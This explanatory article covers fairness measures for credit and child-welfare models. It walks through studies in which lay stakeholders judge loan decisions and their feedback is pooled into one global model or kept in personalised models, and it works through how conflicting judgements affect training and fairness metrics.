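# One Global Model or Many Personalised Models: Using Stakeholder Feedback When People Disagree About Fairness

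## Fairness measures, feedback and the choice between one model and many

Lenders, courts and online platforms use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. One way to make such a model fairer is to ask the people it affects which of its decisions are unfair, and retrain it on their answers. But the answers conflict. Suppose a model refuses a loan to a woman who earns a good salary but started her job four months ago. One of the lender's customers reads the file and calls the refusal unfair because the salary easily covers the repayments, while another calls it fair because four months is too short a record to lend on. The lender can train one model on both answers, which may satisfy neither customer, or train a model for each customer and then choose which one to use.

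Both customers are stakeholders, people who use an AI system's decisions, are responsible for them or are affected by them. The applicant is the decision subject, the person a decision is about. Each customer has a fairness perception, a personal judgement of whether the refusal was fair. A developer creates a feedback instance by attaching that judgement to the case in a form that training can use. A global model learns from all participants' feedback instances together, while a personalised model learns from one person's alone.

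### How a fairness judgement enters training

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It learns from labelled cases, which for loans are past applications. Each has features (income, age, years in employment) and a label, usually whether the borrower repaid. The training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained model scores each new applicant, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. This procedure does not account for fairness, so a developer who wants to use a fairness judgement has to translate it into something the algorithm can work with.

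The most direct way to train a model on feedback is to change a label. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) collected lay people's feedback on a loan model. When a participant marked an application as unfair, they reversed its outcome and added the relabelled application to the training data. In one variant they also added the applications marked as fair, with their outcomes unchanged. A few dozen new cases would hardly change a model trained on tens of thousands, so they reweighted the data to balance the contributions of the old cases and the feedback.

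Under this scheme, the two answers about the woman with the new job become two training cases with the same features and opposite labels. With the usual loss functions, a classifier's best prediction for such a pair is 0.5. If ten people judge the file and seven call the refusal unfair, the best prediction is 0.7, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves the loan. Pooling labels therefore comes close to a majority vote on each file, but people who mark more files have more influence overall. Someone who marks thirty files contributes ten times as many labels as someone who marks three. Because a classifier generalises, a verdict on one file also shifts the scores of similar applicants.

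People can also object to the reasons behind a decision. The first customer may think the model gives too much weight to length of employment and ask for it to count for less. Changing a feature's weight has a much wider effect than changing a label, because it alters how the model treats every applicant.

With a fairness constraint, the developer picks a condition that the decisions must meet, such as equal approval rates for men and women, and looks for the most useful rule that meets it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, analysed the detention of defendants before trial as a problem of maximising public safety subject to a fairness condition. They proved that, for the conditions they studied, the best rule applies different risk thresholds to different groups. Without any condition, the best rule applies a single threshold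 to everyone. Stakeholders choose the condition and need not judge individual cases.

Finally, feedback can take the form of a preference. A person looks at two applicants, two models or two chatbot answers and picks the better one, and the developer fits a scoring function that ranks the chosen option higher. In work on language models, this function is called a reward model, and developers use its scores to train the language model. Comparisons are easy to make, and nobody has to define fairness first. But Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) argue in *EARN Fairness* that indirect methods hide the underlying fairness measure from the people choosing, so their choices may be a poor guide to what they think is fair.

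### Measuring fairness

Checking whether feedback has made a model fairer requires a measure of fairness, and Luo and colleagues count more than 20 popular ones. Most measure either group fairness or individual fairness. Group fairness compares how a model treats whole groups, usually groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or age on which the law restricts discrimination. Individual fairness compares how a model treats single people.

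Three group measures recur in the studies of loan models. The demographic parity ratio (DPR) uses nothing but approval rates:

DPR = lowest group's approval rate ÷ highest group's approval rate

A value of 1 is parity, and Luo and colleagues give 0.8 as the threshold in US law. The other two measures also use the true outcome. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share approved among people who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share approved among people who would not. For women and men, the equal opportunity difference (EOD) and the average odds difference (AOD) are:

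EOD = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

AOD = ½ × [(TPR(women) − TPR(men)) + (FPR(women) − FPR(men))]

EOD and AOD are both zero at parity. EOD is based on an idea from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* argued that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group. Its stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, and AOD averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. The order of subtraction varies, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a minus sign. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, while *End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021) subtracts women's from men's for EOD and men's from women's for AOD.

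Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates only among people who share a characteristic that the lender may legitimately consider. Employed women, for example, must be approved at the same rate as employed men. The definition does not specify which characteristics are legitimate, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that it is hard to find any that do not correlate at least partly with race or another protected attribute.

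Among individual fairness measures, counterfactual fairness (CF) requires that a decision stay the same if only the person's protected attribute were different. In practice, researchers often change the entry for gender in each file, run the model again and report the share of decisions that stay the same. This test is weak if gender can be inferred from other features, and Hardt and colleagues rejected hiding protected attributes from a model for the same reason. Consistency measures how often similar people receive the same decision. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the usual version computes the distance between each applicant's decision and the average decision for the five most similar other applicants, then subtracts the mean of these distances from 1. If the model refuses an applicant but approves four of the five people most similar to her, her distance is 0.8. The score depends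 on what counts as similar, which people also dispute.

### A worked example

If 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, a perfect predictor approves exactly those 130 people. Its EOD is 0 because it approves everyone in both groups who would repay, but its DPR is 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625, which is below 0.8. To raise the DPR to at least 0.8, the lender could approve 64 women instead of 50, but the additional 14 would not repay. It could instead refuse 18 of the men who would repay.

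| Decisions | Men approved | Women approved | DPR | EOD | AOD | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 80 | 50 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 14 more women | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.14 | 14 |
| Refuse 18 more men | 62 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.225 | 0.11 | 18 |
| Approve the right men and 64 women at random | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | −0.36 | 0.14 | 50 |

On average, the random draw gives loans to 32 women who would repay and 32 who would not, yet its DPR is as good as that of the lender who chose carefully. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity in general because a lender can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Only EOD reveals the problem. AOD does no better than DPR here, because a negative gap in true positive rates offsets part of a positive gap in false positive rates.

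Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever groups repay at different rates. This objection is strong if the repayment records are a fair standard. Someone who thinks women in this population repay less often because of earlier discrimination may accept 14 defaults to correct it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

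Real models make mistakes, and then the conflict spreads to other measures. Suppose a model approves 90% of the people who would repay, among men and women alike, and that 90% of the people it approves do repay, again in both groups. The arithmetic leaves no freedom after that. The model must approve 72 men who would repay and 8 of the 20 who would not, along with 45 women who would repay and 5 of the 50 who would not. The false positive rate is 40% for men and 10% for women. Chouldechova derived the general relation, in which p is the share of a group that belongs to the positive class (here, people who would repay), PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out right, and FNR is 1 minus the true positive rate:

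FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same, the groups cannot match on both kinds of error unless the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) showed in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies even two of the three classic notions: equal score distributions, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in each group. Some combinations of other measures are possible. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) identified the 12 largest possible sets of seven common measures that can hold together, none with more than three members. Two stakeholders who apply different measures to the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions about its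 fairness and both be right, and if their measures are incompatible, retraining the model cannot satisfy them both.

### What a developer can do with conflicting answers

The simplest approach is to pool all the feedback into one global model. Taka and colleagues say their version "blends" people's perceptions. The lender gets a single model that it can apply to everyone, but loses any record of who disagreed with whom.

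Keeping a personalised model for each person preserves that record. The first customer's model approves the woman's loan and the second customer's model refuses it, as each customer would want. But she gets only one decision, and the law limits how differently a lender may treat its applicants, so somebody still has to choose a model.

A third option is to model each person and let the models vote on every new case, as in WeBuildAI, a framework for distributing food donations. This requires choosing an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many judgements into one, and the choice can change the decision. If one customer would approve a loan and another would refuse it, a majority vote ends in a tie. The loan is approved if anyone may veto a refusal, and refused if anyone may veto an approval. Voting can also give each person equal weight, however many loan files they marked.

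Alternatively, people can agree on a fairness rule before anyone trains a model. In the process that Luo and colleagues propose, stakeholders learn what the measures mean, state their own preferences and then negotiate a shared choice, which a developer could impose as a constraint. Stakeholders then debate principles instead of individual cases, which at least lets them give each other reasons.

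### Three sources of disagreement

Which of these courses makes sense depends on why the two customers disagree. One may have made an error, such as misreading the salary or clicking the wrong button at the end of a long session. They may have had different information, or they may hold different values and would still disagree given the same facts.

Researchers who study data annotation, the work of labelling data for machine learning, make similar distinctions. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five categories: error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions; instructions that give too little guidance; data that contain too little information; judgements that depend on the annotator's own values; and annotators who are the wrong people to ask. A survey, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), cites an earlier scheme that divides disagreement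 into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

Disagreement caused by missing information is easy to mistake for a clash of values. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text containing a reclaimed slur. Nobody can tell whether it is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. In the loan file, the missing fact might be that the woman did the same work for another firm for nine years. If only one of the customers assumes something like that, their answers will differ even though they may share the same principles. An ambiguous question can also cause disagreement. Customers might take "Is this decision unfair?" to mean that the model has misjudged her ability to repay, or that it has used a reason no lender should use.

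Disagreements caused by error, missing information or conviction all appear in the training data as two labels that do not match, but they need different remedies. Retraining or filtering annotators deals with error, and clearer instructions or fuller files deal with missing information. One way to tell error from conviction is to show the same person the same file again some weeks later, since people are unlikely to repeat a slip but will probably apply the same principle again. Harvey and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research report such a check. The check is not foolproof, because people's understanding of a question can change as they work through cases.

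Pooling suits random error well because different people's slips tend to cancel out, whereas a personalised model keeps them because it learns from only one person's few answers. Pooling is less suited to disagreements about values. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that in tasks such as detecting hate speech, annotators' disagreements can be rooted in their value systems, and in those cases averaging discards what the annotators were expressing. Harvey and colleagues suggest tighter instructions for subjective labels, which is sensible when a team wants to measure one defined concept. With fairness feedback, tighter instructions would mean telling people which values to apply after inviting them to supply their own. If the two customers still disagree once both know about the nine years and have understood the question, more data will not resolve the disagreement, and the lender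 has to decide whose judgement counts.

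## What people disagree about when they judge a credit model

The two customers disagreed about one loan file, but people who judge a whole model have more to disagree about. They have to decide which applicants need protection, what treating them fairly would mean, and how far the model may fall short of that. AI developers usually settle these questions themselves. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people with no training in AI to answer them.

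### The credit study

The participants had ten nationalities between them, most were in their twenties or thirties, and 14 had applied for a loan before. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, examining a model trained on the German Credit data, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features for each, from age and savings to whether the person has a registered telephone. The model classified applicants as having good or bad credit, and was right in 76% of the 200 cases that participants could inspect.

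Participants first picked the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness and ranked them. They paired features with fairness measures, either choosing from eight existing ones or describing their own. For each pair, they set a threshold between 0% and 100% for the largest deviation from a perfect result they would accept. Finally, the researcher told them that measures can conflict and invited them to reorder their lists.

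Luo and colleagues analysed only 26 of the 30 participants because the other four had understood the first task differently. Those four picked features that a model should use to work out whether someone can afford a loan, such as the amount requested, and left out gender as irrelevant. The other 26 picked features that they did not want to count against anyone, and 21 of them included gender. Adding up all 30 participants' choices would have mixed requests to use a feature with requests that it not count against anyone.

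The researchers also set aside remarks by three of the 26, who wanted certain features removed from the model. The exclusions make sense because the study was about the fairness of outcomes, but they leave out a disagreement that a lender would run into. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people write fairness criteria of any kind for a similar model. Twelve of them wrote rules about which features the model may use or how much weight each may have. Such rules made up 18 of the 47 criteria, more than any other type.

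### Whom to protect

The 26 participants each chose between 1 and 11 features, with an average of 6.15. Credit amount was the only one of the 20 features that nobody chose. Experts who work with these data usually protect age, gender and foreign-worker status, and the participants largely agreed, with at least 20 people listing each of the three. But eight people ranked a different feature first, and four of them ranked the telephone first.

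They gave different kinds of reasons. Sixteen people said that a feature such as age has nothing to do with repaying a loan. That is partly a factual claim, which a lender could check against its records. Twelve objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels, and this objection would stand even if age predicted default very well. Eight objected to prejudging people's choices, such as the purpose of the loan.

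Two people who both choose age as a protected attribute may still want to protect different applicants. The researchers had defined the protected group as people under 25. In the follow-up study, participants set their own boundaries, and one also protected applicants over 65.

Ten of the 26 participants also changed their priority lists at the end of the session. Nine reordered their lists, eight of them by moving a single feature. The tenth replaced credit history with age, having decided that credit history matters for a loan and age does not, so age was the feature that needed protecting. The researcher had invited participants to reconsider, and nobody came back for a second session, so it is unclear whether the changes would have lasted. A personalised model built from one session may capture a view that the person is still revising.

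### How to protect them

The participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a measure. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a custom measure 28 times, and equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, 20 times. They chose conditional statistical parity and consistency 18 times each, and equalised odds 10 times. The remaining three pairs used two other group measures. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the measures that experts use most.

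| Feature | People who chose it (of 26) | Most common measure, or joint most common | People who used it | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | Custom | 7 | Varied |
| Foreign worker | 21 | Equalised odds | 5 | 3.20% |
| Age | 20 | Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone | 15 | Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents | 12 | Conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
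| Purpose of loan | 10 | Custom | 3 | Varied |

No measure won a majority for any of these features, and for gender alone people used seven different ones. Their choices also imply different fixes. Counterfactual fairness for the telephone feature means that the decision stays the same whether or not the applicant has a telephone, and removing the feature from the model's inputs guarantees this. Equalised odds for foreign workers means equal error rates for foreign workers and everyone else, and a lender may need to know who is a foreign worker to achieve them.

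Most custom measures combined existing ones. For example, two people wanted the model to satisfy both counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity for gender. Each combination is stricter than either measure alone, and some may be impossible to satisfy because many measures conflict.

Twenty of the 26 participants switched measures between features. Eight used two different measures, ten used three and two used four. Much earlier research looked for the one measure a group likes best, but a single measure would misrepresent most of these participants.

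People were more consistent in a study of child welfare. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight people from social work programmes and four parents about an algorithm that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race, the researchers asked whether a fair algorithm should ignore the attribute, label equal shares of each group as high risk, or be equally accurate for each group. On average, participants gave the same answer for 4.4 of the five attributes. The contrast with the credit study may be due to the different subject or to the questions, since agreeing to equal accuracy for every attribute is easier than picking the same option out of nine each time.

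Demographic parity was absent from the credit study, but the child welfare interviews also show that people did not reject it in general. Participants in those interviews supported it in 43.3% of their answers, compared with 66.7% for equal accuracy and 41.7% for ignoring the attribute. In the follow-up credit study, two people combined demographic parity with counterfactual fairness.

Cheng and colleagues found that some of the disagreement in the interviews came from participants interpreting the question differently. Some thought they were being asked whether equal rates would be enough to make the algorithm fair. Others thought they were being asked whether equal rates are necessary for fairness, or whether somebody should force the algorithm to produce them. Participants who gave different answers therefore did not always hold conflicting views.

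### How much unfairness to accept

Participants accepted average deviations of 3.2% to 6% for the four pairs with an average in the table. The deviations they accepted for custom measures varied much more, from 0.5% for a combined test of gender to 40% for a combined test of the loan's purpose. Luo and colleagues compare these figures with the 20% deviation that US law tolerates and the 10% that developers often allow, and conclude that lay people are stricter than experts.

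That is probably right, but the comparison is rough. The legal figure applies to the demographic parity ratio, and a ratio of 0.8 can mean a gap of 16 percentage points, as between approval rates of 80% and 64%. No participant chose demographic parity, so none set a threshold for that ratio. The participants' own thresholds are also hard to compare. A 5% threshold allows one decision in twenty to change under counterfactual fairness, but a gap of five percentage points between groups under equal opportunity. The tasks also did not ask participants how many good loans they would give up to meet their thresholds, so they could be strict without weighing that loss.

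In the follow-up study, most thresholds fell between 0% and 20%, but two people rejected a single threshold because they thought the acceptable level depends on the situation. People with several criteria also disagreed about how many a model has to pass. Two required all of them, while others accepted a model that passed some, or the most important ones.

Such small studies show the range of opinions better than they show how common each one is. Of the 26 participants, 20 switched measures, but even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 89%. They were volunteers recruited locally through social media and a university, and nearly all had a degree. They judged one old dataset and had no loan of their own at stake.

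### The same complaint, opposite changes

People can therefore disagree about whom to protect, how to protect them and how much unfairness to accept. An answer of "unfair" does not show which of these they disagree about. In the earlier example, 80 men and 50 women would repay. Suppose the model adds a small bonus to women's scores and approves 68 of these men (85%) and 35 of these women (70%). Five of the women are approved only because of the bonus.

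One customer changes the entry for gender in the files, sees some decisions change and calls the model unfair. She wants the bonus removed, which would cut women's approval rate to 60%. Another compares the two approval rates, finds a gap of 15 points and also calls the model unfair, but wants a larger bonus. A third uses the same measure but accepts a gap of up to 20 points, and has no complaint. A fourth cares only about telephones. If the lender records only whether each customer calls the model unfair, the first two appear to agree even though they want opposite changes.

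Real feedback has the same problem. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) showed 388 people online the decisions of a model trained on a financial company's loan records and let them mark applications as fair or unfair. About two thirds of the 2,637 "unfair" marks were on applications that the model had approved. If a developer reversed the decision on every application marked unfair, as in the relabelling method described earlier, most of the changes would turn approvals into refusals.

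The participants could also change the weights of features, and 230 of them did. The original model approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens. When Nakao and colleagues recalculated the decisions with each person's weights, the ratio rose for 115 people, to an average of 0.91, and fell for the other 115, to an average of 0.63.

The two halves differed in the weight they gave to features such as the credit risk level and the type of loan, which affected foreigners and citizens unequally. They did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, so the even split probably was not a disagreement over how to treat foreigners. The system did not show people the effects of their changes, so many who widened the gap may not have known it.

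### Role, country and self-interest

If opinions followed people's roles or nationalities, a lender could consult a few representatives of each group. Roles do seem to matter at Kiva, a US nonprofit through which people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops about the system that recommends loans to Kiva's lenders, held with nine employees from five departments. It reports that employees tend to prioritise the concerns of the people they work with most closely: borrowers, lenders or the local organisations that arrange the loans.

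One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders which loans deserve attention. Each workshop still agreed on three indicators to watch. The most popular were whether lenders come back and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. The employees could not combine the indicators into an overall judgement of fairness, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. No borrowers or lenders took part, so the study shows how staff represent their interests, which borrowers and lenders may see differently.

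In the child welfare interviews, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues saw no difference in the pattern of answers between the social work participants and the parents, but with only twelve people they could hardly have detected one. Two of the eight social work participants (25%) and two of the four parents (50%) rejected equal accuracy as a requirement. If one fewer parent had rejected it, the percentages would be equal.

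The same interviews contain the clearest evidence of agreement. Participants compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child the algorithm should prioritise, if either. A majority agreed on 11 pairs, though all twelve agreed on only one, in which one allegation was much more serious. At least ten of the twelve would give equal priority to two cases that differed only in the family's race. Yet the participants split six to six on whether the algorithm should know the family's race. Even people who shared the goal of avoiding racial bias wanted opposite rules. One feared that this knowledge would let in systemic racism, while another thought the algorithm needed it to counteract racial bias.

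Evidence on self-interest is mostly indirect. Wang, Harper and Zhu had found that people consider an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour, so Luo and colleagues never told participants which credit rating they would receive. In the follow-up study, 13 of the 18 people thought about biases that others might face, and five started from a disadvantage of their own; one was an immigrant whom a lender had once turned down. Real applicants, who have a loan at stake, may think less about others.

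Nakao and colleagues gave each participant their country's scores on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and compared people with high and low scores, rather than comparing countries directly. Participants from countries less comfortable with uncertainty marked an average of 7.4 applications as unfair, compared with 4.5 for the rest. The researchers suggest that Portuguese people might therefore judge more harshly than Swedes, but say they lack the data to confirm it. Of the 388 participants, 345 came from Europe, and a national average is weak evidence about any one person.

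When the researchers averaged the suggested weights within each cultural group, every group's average raised foreigners' relative approval rate, to between 0.79 and 0.89. Averaging everyone's weights brought the ratio to 0.814, just above the legal threshold of 0.8. Yet half of the people who changed weights would have lowered the ratio on their own. Averages vary less than individuals do, but the contrast between the group and individual results is still large.

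## Feedback from 58 people on a loan model, pooled and kept apart

One way to combine conflicting feedback is to average the weights people suggest, and another is to pool the cases they relabel. In *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) pooled relabelled cases from 58 people on a loan model. They trained both a global model and personalised models, so readers can compare how the same judgements affect each.

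The team revised the paper in October 2024 and retitled it *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*. The revision adds a second study, in which 66 people watched their own models change. Some of its results for the first study differ from those in the 2023 version.

### The loan model

The researchers used 100,000 loan records that the lender Home Credit had released for a public competition, 70% to train the model and 30% to test it. The records show which clients had difficulty paying. They cut the 120 features to 49 by dropping those with many missing values or unclear descriptions. Three of the 49 were protected attributes: gender, marital status and age.

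They built the model with XGBoost, software that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of tests, such as whether their income exceeds a certain amount, until each applicant reaches a leaf, which has a score. The software builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The model then adds up an applicant's scores from all the trees and converts the sum into a probability. The method was popular well before this study. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report in *XGBoost* that it was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015.

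Before any feedback, the model was right about 66.58% of the test cases. Its consistency score, computed over ten similar applicants, was 0.59. Its group measures were poor too:

| Protected attribute | DPR | EOD | AOD | Predictive parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| Age | 0.46 | −0.39 | −0.44 | −0.07 |

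The predictive parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of approvals that turn out to be correct. All three DPRs are below 0.8. The disparity is largest for age, where the group with the lowest approval rate got loans less than half as often as the group with the highest.

### What the participants saw

The interface resembled one that Nakao and colleagues had designed with 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan, all of whom had applied for a loan before. In online workshops, the participants discussed four invented applications. An imaginary AI approved one from a homeowner with a very good credit score who wanted a small loan for a used car. It refused another with very similar details, which looked plainly unfair. Participants often used income, loan amount and employment to try to work out whether an applicant could afford the loan. They also asked to compare similar applications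 and change the importance of features, and the interface let users do both.

In Taka and colleagues' version, one tab listed 1,000 applications with the model's decision and confidence for each. A graph showed how similar other applications were to the selected one. A second tab showed each feature's influence on the decisions and its DPR. Participants could open an application, mark the decision as fair or unfair, and change feature weights with sliders.

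The researchers recruited 60 people with no background in AI through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded two because of problems with their data. After a short tutorial, participants had 20 minutes to give feedback. All 58 marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 also changed weights. The model did not change while they worked, so they were arguably "flying blind", as the researchers put it. The researchers did not randomise the order of the applications, so many people judged the same ones.

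### Three ways to use the feedback

The simplest method, Labels, uses every mark, adding "unfair" applications with the outcome reversed and "fair" ones unchanged.

The 1,000 applications came from a part of the Home Credit data that does not include outcomes, so participants judged the model's own predictions. A "fair" mark adds the model's prediction to the training data as if it were a known outcome, and an "unfair" mark adds the opposite prediction in the same way. Neither can be checked against what the applicant later did.

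Labels_Unfair uses only the "unfair" marks and discards the rest.

Labels+Weights uses only feedback that includes both a mark and changed weights. It treats the marks as Labels does and passes the changed weights to an XGBoost setting called feature weights. This setting works through column subsampling, a technique described by Chen and Guestrin in which trees are built from random selections of features to keep the model from fitting quirks of the training data. Feature weights change the odds that a feature is selected. If someone asks for car ownership to count for less, it will be selected less often, but a tree that does use it can rely on it as heavily as before. Without column subsampling, the setting has no effect. In the logistic regression model that Nakao and colleagues used, by contrast, a weight multiplies a feature's value directly, so halving the weight halves the feature's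 contribution to the score.

### When 35 people disagree with 23

An invented case shows what pooling does to a disagreement. Suppose all 58 participants judge the same refusal, and 35 call it unfair while 23 call it fair. Under Labels, the global model's training data then include 35 copies of the application labelled "approve" and 23 labelled "refuse". The copies have identical features, so every tree sorts them into the same leaf. Chen and Guestrin give the formula for the best score of a leaf:

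leaf score = −(sum of g) ÷ (sum of h + λ)

The sums run over all cases in the leaf. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no labels, g = p − y and h = p(1 − p), where p is the current predicted probability of approval and y is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The penalty λ keeps scores small in leaves with little evidence.

If the prediction starts at 0.5, each "approve" label contributes −0.5 to the sum of g and each "refuse" label contributes +0.5. The total is −17.5 + 11.5 = −6. Each label adds 0.25 to the sum of h, which makes 14.5. Leaving λ aside, the score is 6 ÷ 14.5 = 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. This matches the share of people who called the refusal unfair, 35 out of 58. Later trees hardly change the prediction, because the remaining errors in the leaf cancel out.

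A personalised model for one of the 35 people is trained on only one label for this application. Its leaf score is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 after one tree, and further trees push it towards 1. For one of the 23, the prediction moves towards 0 in the same way. Real models take more steps because XGBoost shrinks each tree's contribution. Old records of similar applicants also fall in the same leaf and pull the prediction towards those applicants' outcomes.

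With a threshold of 0.5, the global model approves the loan despite the 23 people who disagreed. Its prediction of 0.60 looks like the view of someone slightly in favour, though perhaps nobody in the example holds that view. If six of the 35 changed their minds, the prediction would fall to 0.50.

Labels_Unfair discards the 23 "fair" marks. The global model then has 35 labels for this application, all of them "approve", and its prediction moves towards 1, as it would if all 58 people had objected. If only one person had objected, the one remaining label would still be "approve", though it would carry less weight. Every "unfair" mark on an application reverses the same decision, so this method cannot capture disagreement about that application. People can still move the model in opposite directions by objecting to different decisions, for example if one objects to a refusal and another to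 the approval of a similar applicant.

In the example, discarding the "fair" marks leaves the training data with no record of the 23 people who looked at the refusal and accepted it. There are still reasonable grounds for discarding such marks, because they only repeat the model's own predictions and a hurried participant may click "fair" on a file that raised no immediate concern.

### How much one person counts

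Taka and colleagues reweighted the training cases to "equalize the contributions" of the feedback and the existing data, but they give no formula. If this means the two sets have equal total weight, feedback makes up half the weight in every model, and each person's share is that half divided by the number of people whose feedback the model uses.

In the global model, 58 people share half of the total weight, so each has 0.86% on average. In a personalised model, one person has the full 50%, which is 58 times as much. With Labels+Weights, at most 49 people share the half, and the average is about 1%.

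In the global model, people who mark more applications have more influence. Personalised models remove that advantage. If one person marks 30 applications and another marks three, both have the same total weight in their own models, so each of the three marks counts ten times as much as each of the 30. If the old data consist of 70,000 records, each of the three marks outweighs 23,000 of them, so one wrong click could distort that person's model.

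The reweighting also weakens the penalty λ, which normally limits how much a single case can affect a leaf score. With λ set to 1, one "approve" label of ordinary weight would produce a leaf score of 0.4, compared with 2 without the penalty. When that label has the weight of thousands of cases, the penalty has little effect.

In the 2023 version, the researchers added each person's marks one at a time, in the order the person made them, and retrained the personalised model from scratch after each one. If they rebalanced the weights at every step, the first mark alone weighed as much as the original dataset.

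### Results for the global model

The 2023 version reports how much each method changed the global model, as a percentage of the original value. A plus sign in the table always means an improvement, so for EOD and AOD it means a smaller gap.

| Measure | Labels | Labels_Unfair | Labels+Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.66% | −2.13% | −1.14% |
| Consistency | +0.07% | −0.87% | −0.48% |
| DPR, gender | +0.06% | +1.57% | +0.06% |
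| DPR, marital status | −3.57% | +5.50% | −3.90% |
| DPR, age | +0.23% | +0.20% | −5.77% |
| EOD, gender | −2.15% | +3.89% | +2.57% |
| EOD, marital status | −10.91% | +16.32% | −5.63% |
| EOD, age | +0.67% | −2.66% | −8.40% |
| AOD, gender | +2.08% | +9.56% | +1.03% |
| AOD, marital status | −10.26% | +15.52% | −14.20% |
| AOD, age | −1.64% | +4.67% | −5.31% |

Accuracy fell with every method. The 2024 revision reports the largest drop, from 66.59% to 64.95%, or about 16 more errors per thousand applicants, where an error is a decision that conflicts with the payment records. Participants who object to a feature that helps predict payment trouble are asking for a change that causes some of these errors, though they may not realise it.

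Labels_Unfair reduced accuracy the most, but it was the only method that improved a group measure for all three protected attributes, which it did for both DPR and AOD. Taka and colleagues consider it the most promising way to pool feedback. The gains were modest. DPR rose from 0.76 to about 0.77 for gender and from 0.65 to about 0.69 for marital status, and it stayed at 0.46 for age. None of the three reached 0.8. The revision reports average gains of 2.02% in DPR and 7.01% in EOD. Gains of that size would raise a DPR of 0.65 to 0.66 and narrow an EOD gap of 23 percentage points to about 21.

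Alongside these improvements, Labels_Unfair widened the predictive parity gap, which the table does not include, for all three attributes. For age, the gap grew from about 7 percentage points to about 11, so the reliability of approvals differed more between age groups. Such a trade-off is unsurprising under Chouldechova's formula when groups repay at different rates. A stakeholder who cares most about approvals being equally reliable across groups could reasonably say that the feedback made the model less fair.

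It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to chance. The researchers evaluated three methods on five group measures, and two of the 15 combinations improved for all three attributes. If each change had an even chance of being an improvement, about two combinations would do so by chance. This estimate is rough because the measures are related to one another, and a 16% gain for marital status is harder to attribute to chance than a 0.2% gain for age. But the 2023 table gives no margins of error. It also shows Labels+Weights lowering DPR for marital status and age, whereas the revision lists that method among those that improved DPR, EOD and AOD.

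Some of the percentages also make small changes look large. The 2023 version describes a 280% change in conditional demographic disparity for age as a vast improvement. This metric compares groups' shares of rejections and approvals within similar categories of applicants. Its original value was 0.0003, so the change was less than 0.001.

### Results for the personalised models

In the 2023 version, most people's "unfair" marks improved DPR and AOD for gender in their personalised models. For marital status and age, the great majority of people's marks made both measures worse. The revision is more favourable and reports average gains for the personalised models, though smaller than for the global model. About a quarter of participants (14 or 15 people) lowered DPR for gender. The revision found no effect of participants' demographics, but with 58 people only a large effect would have been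 detectable.

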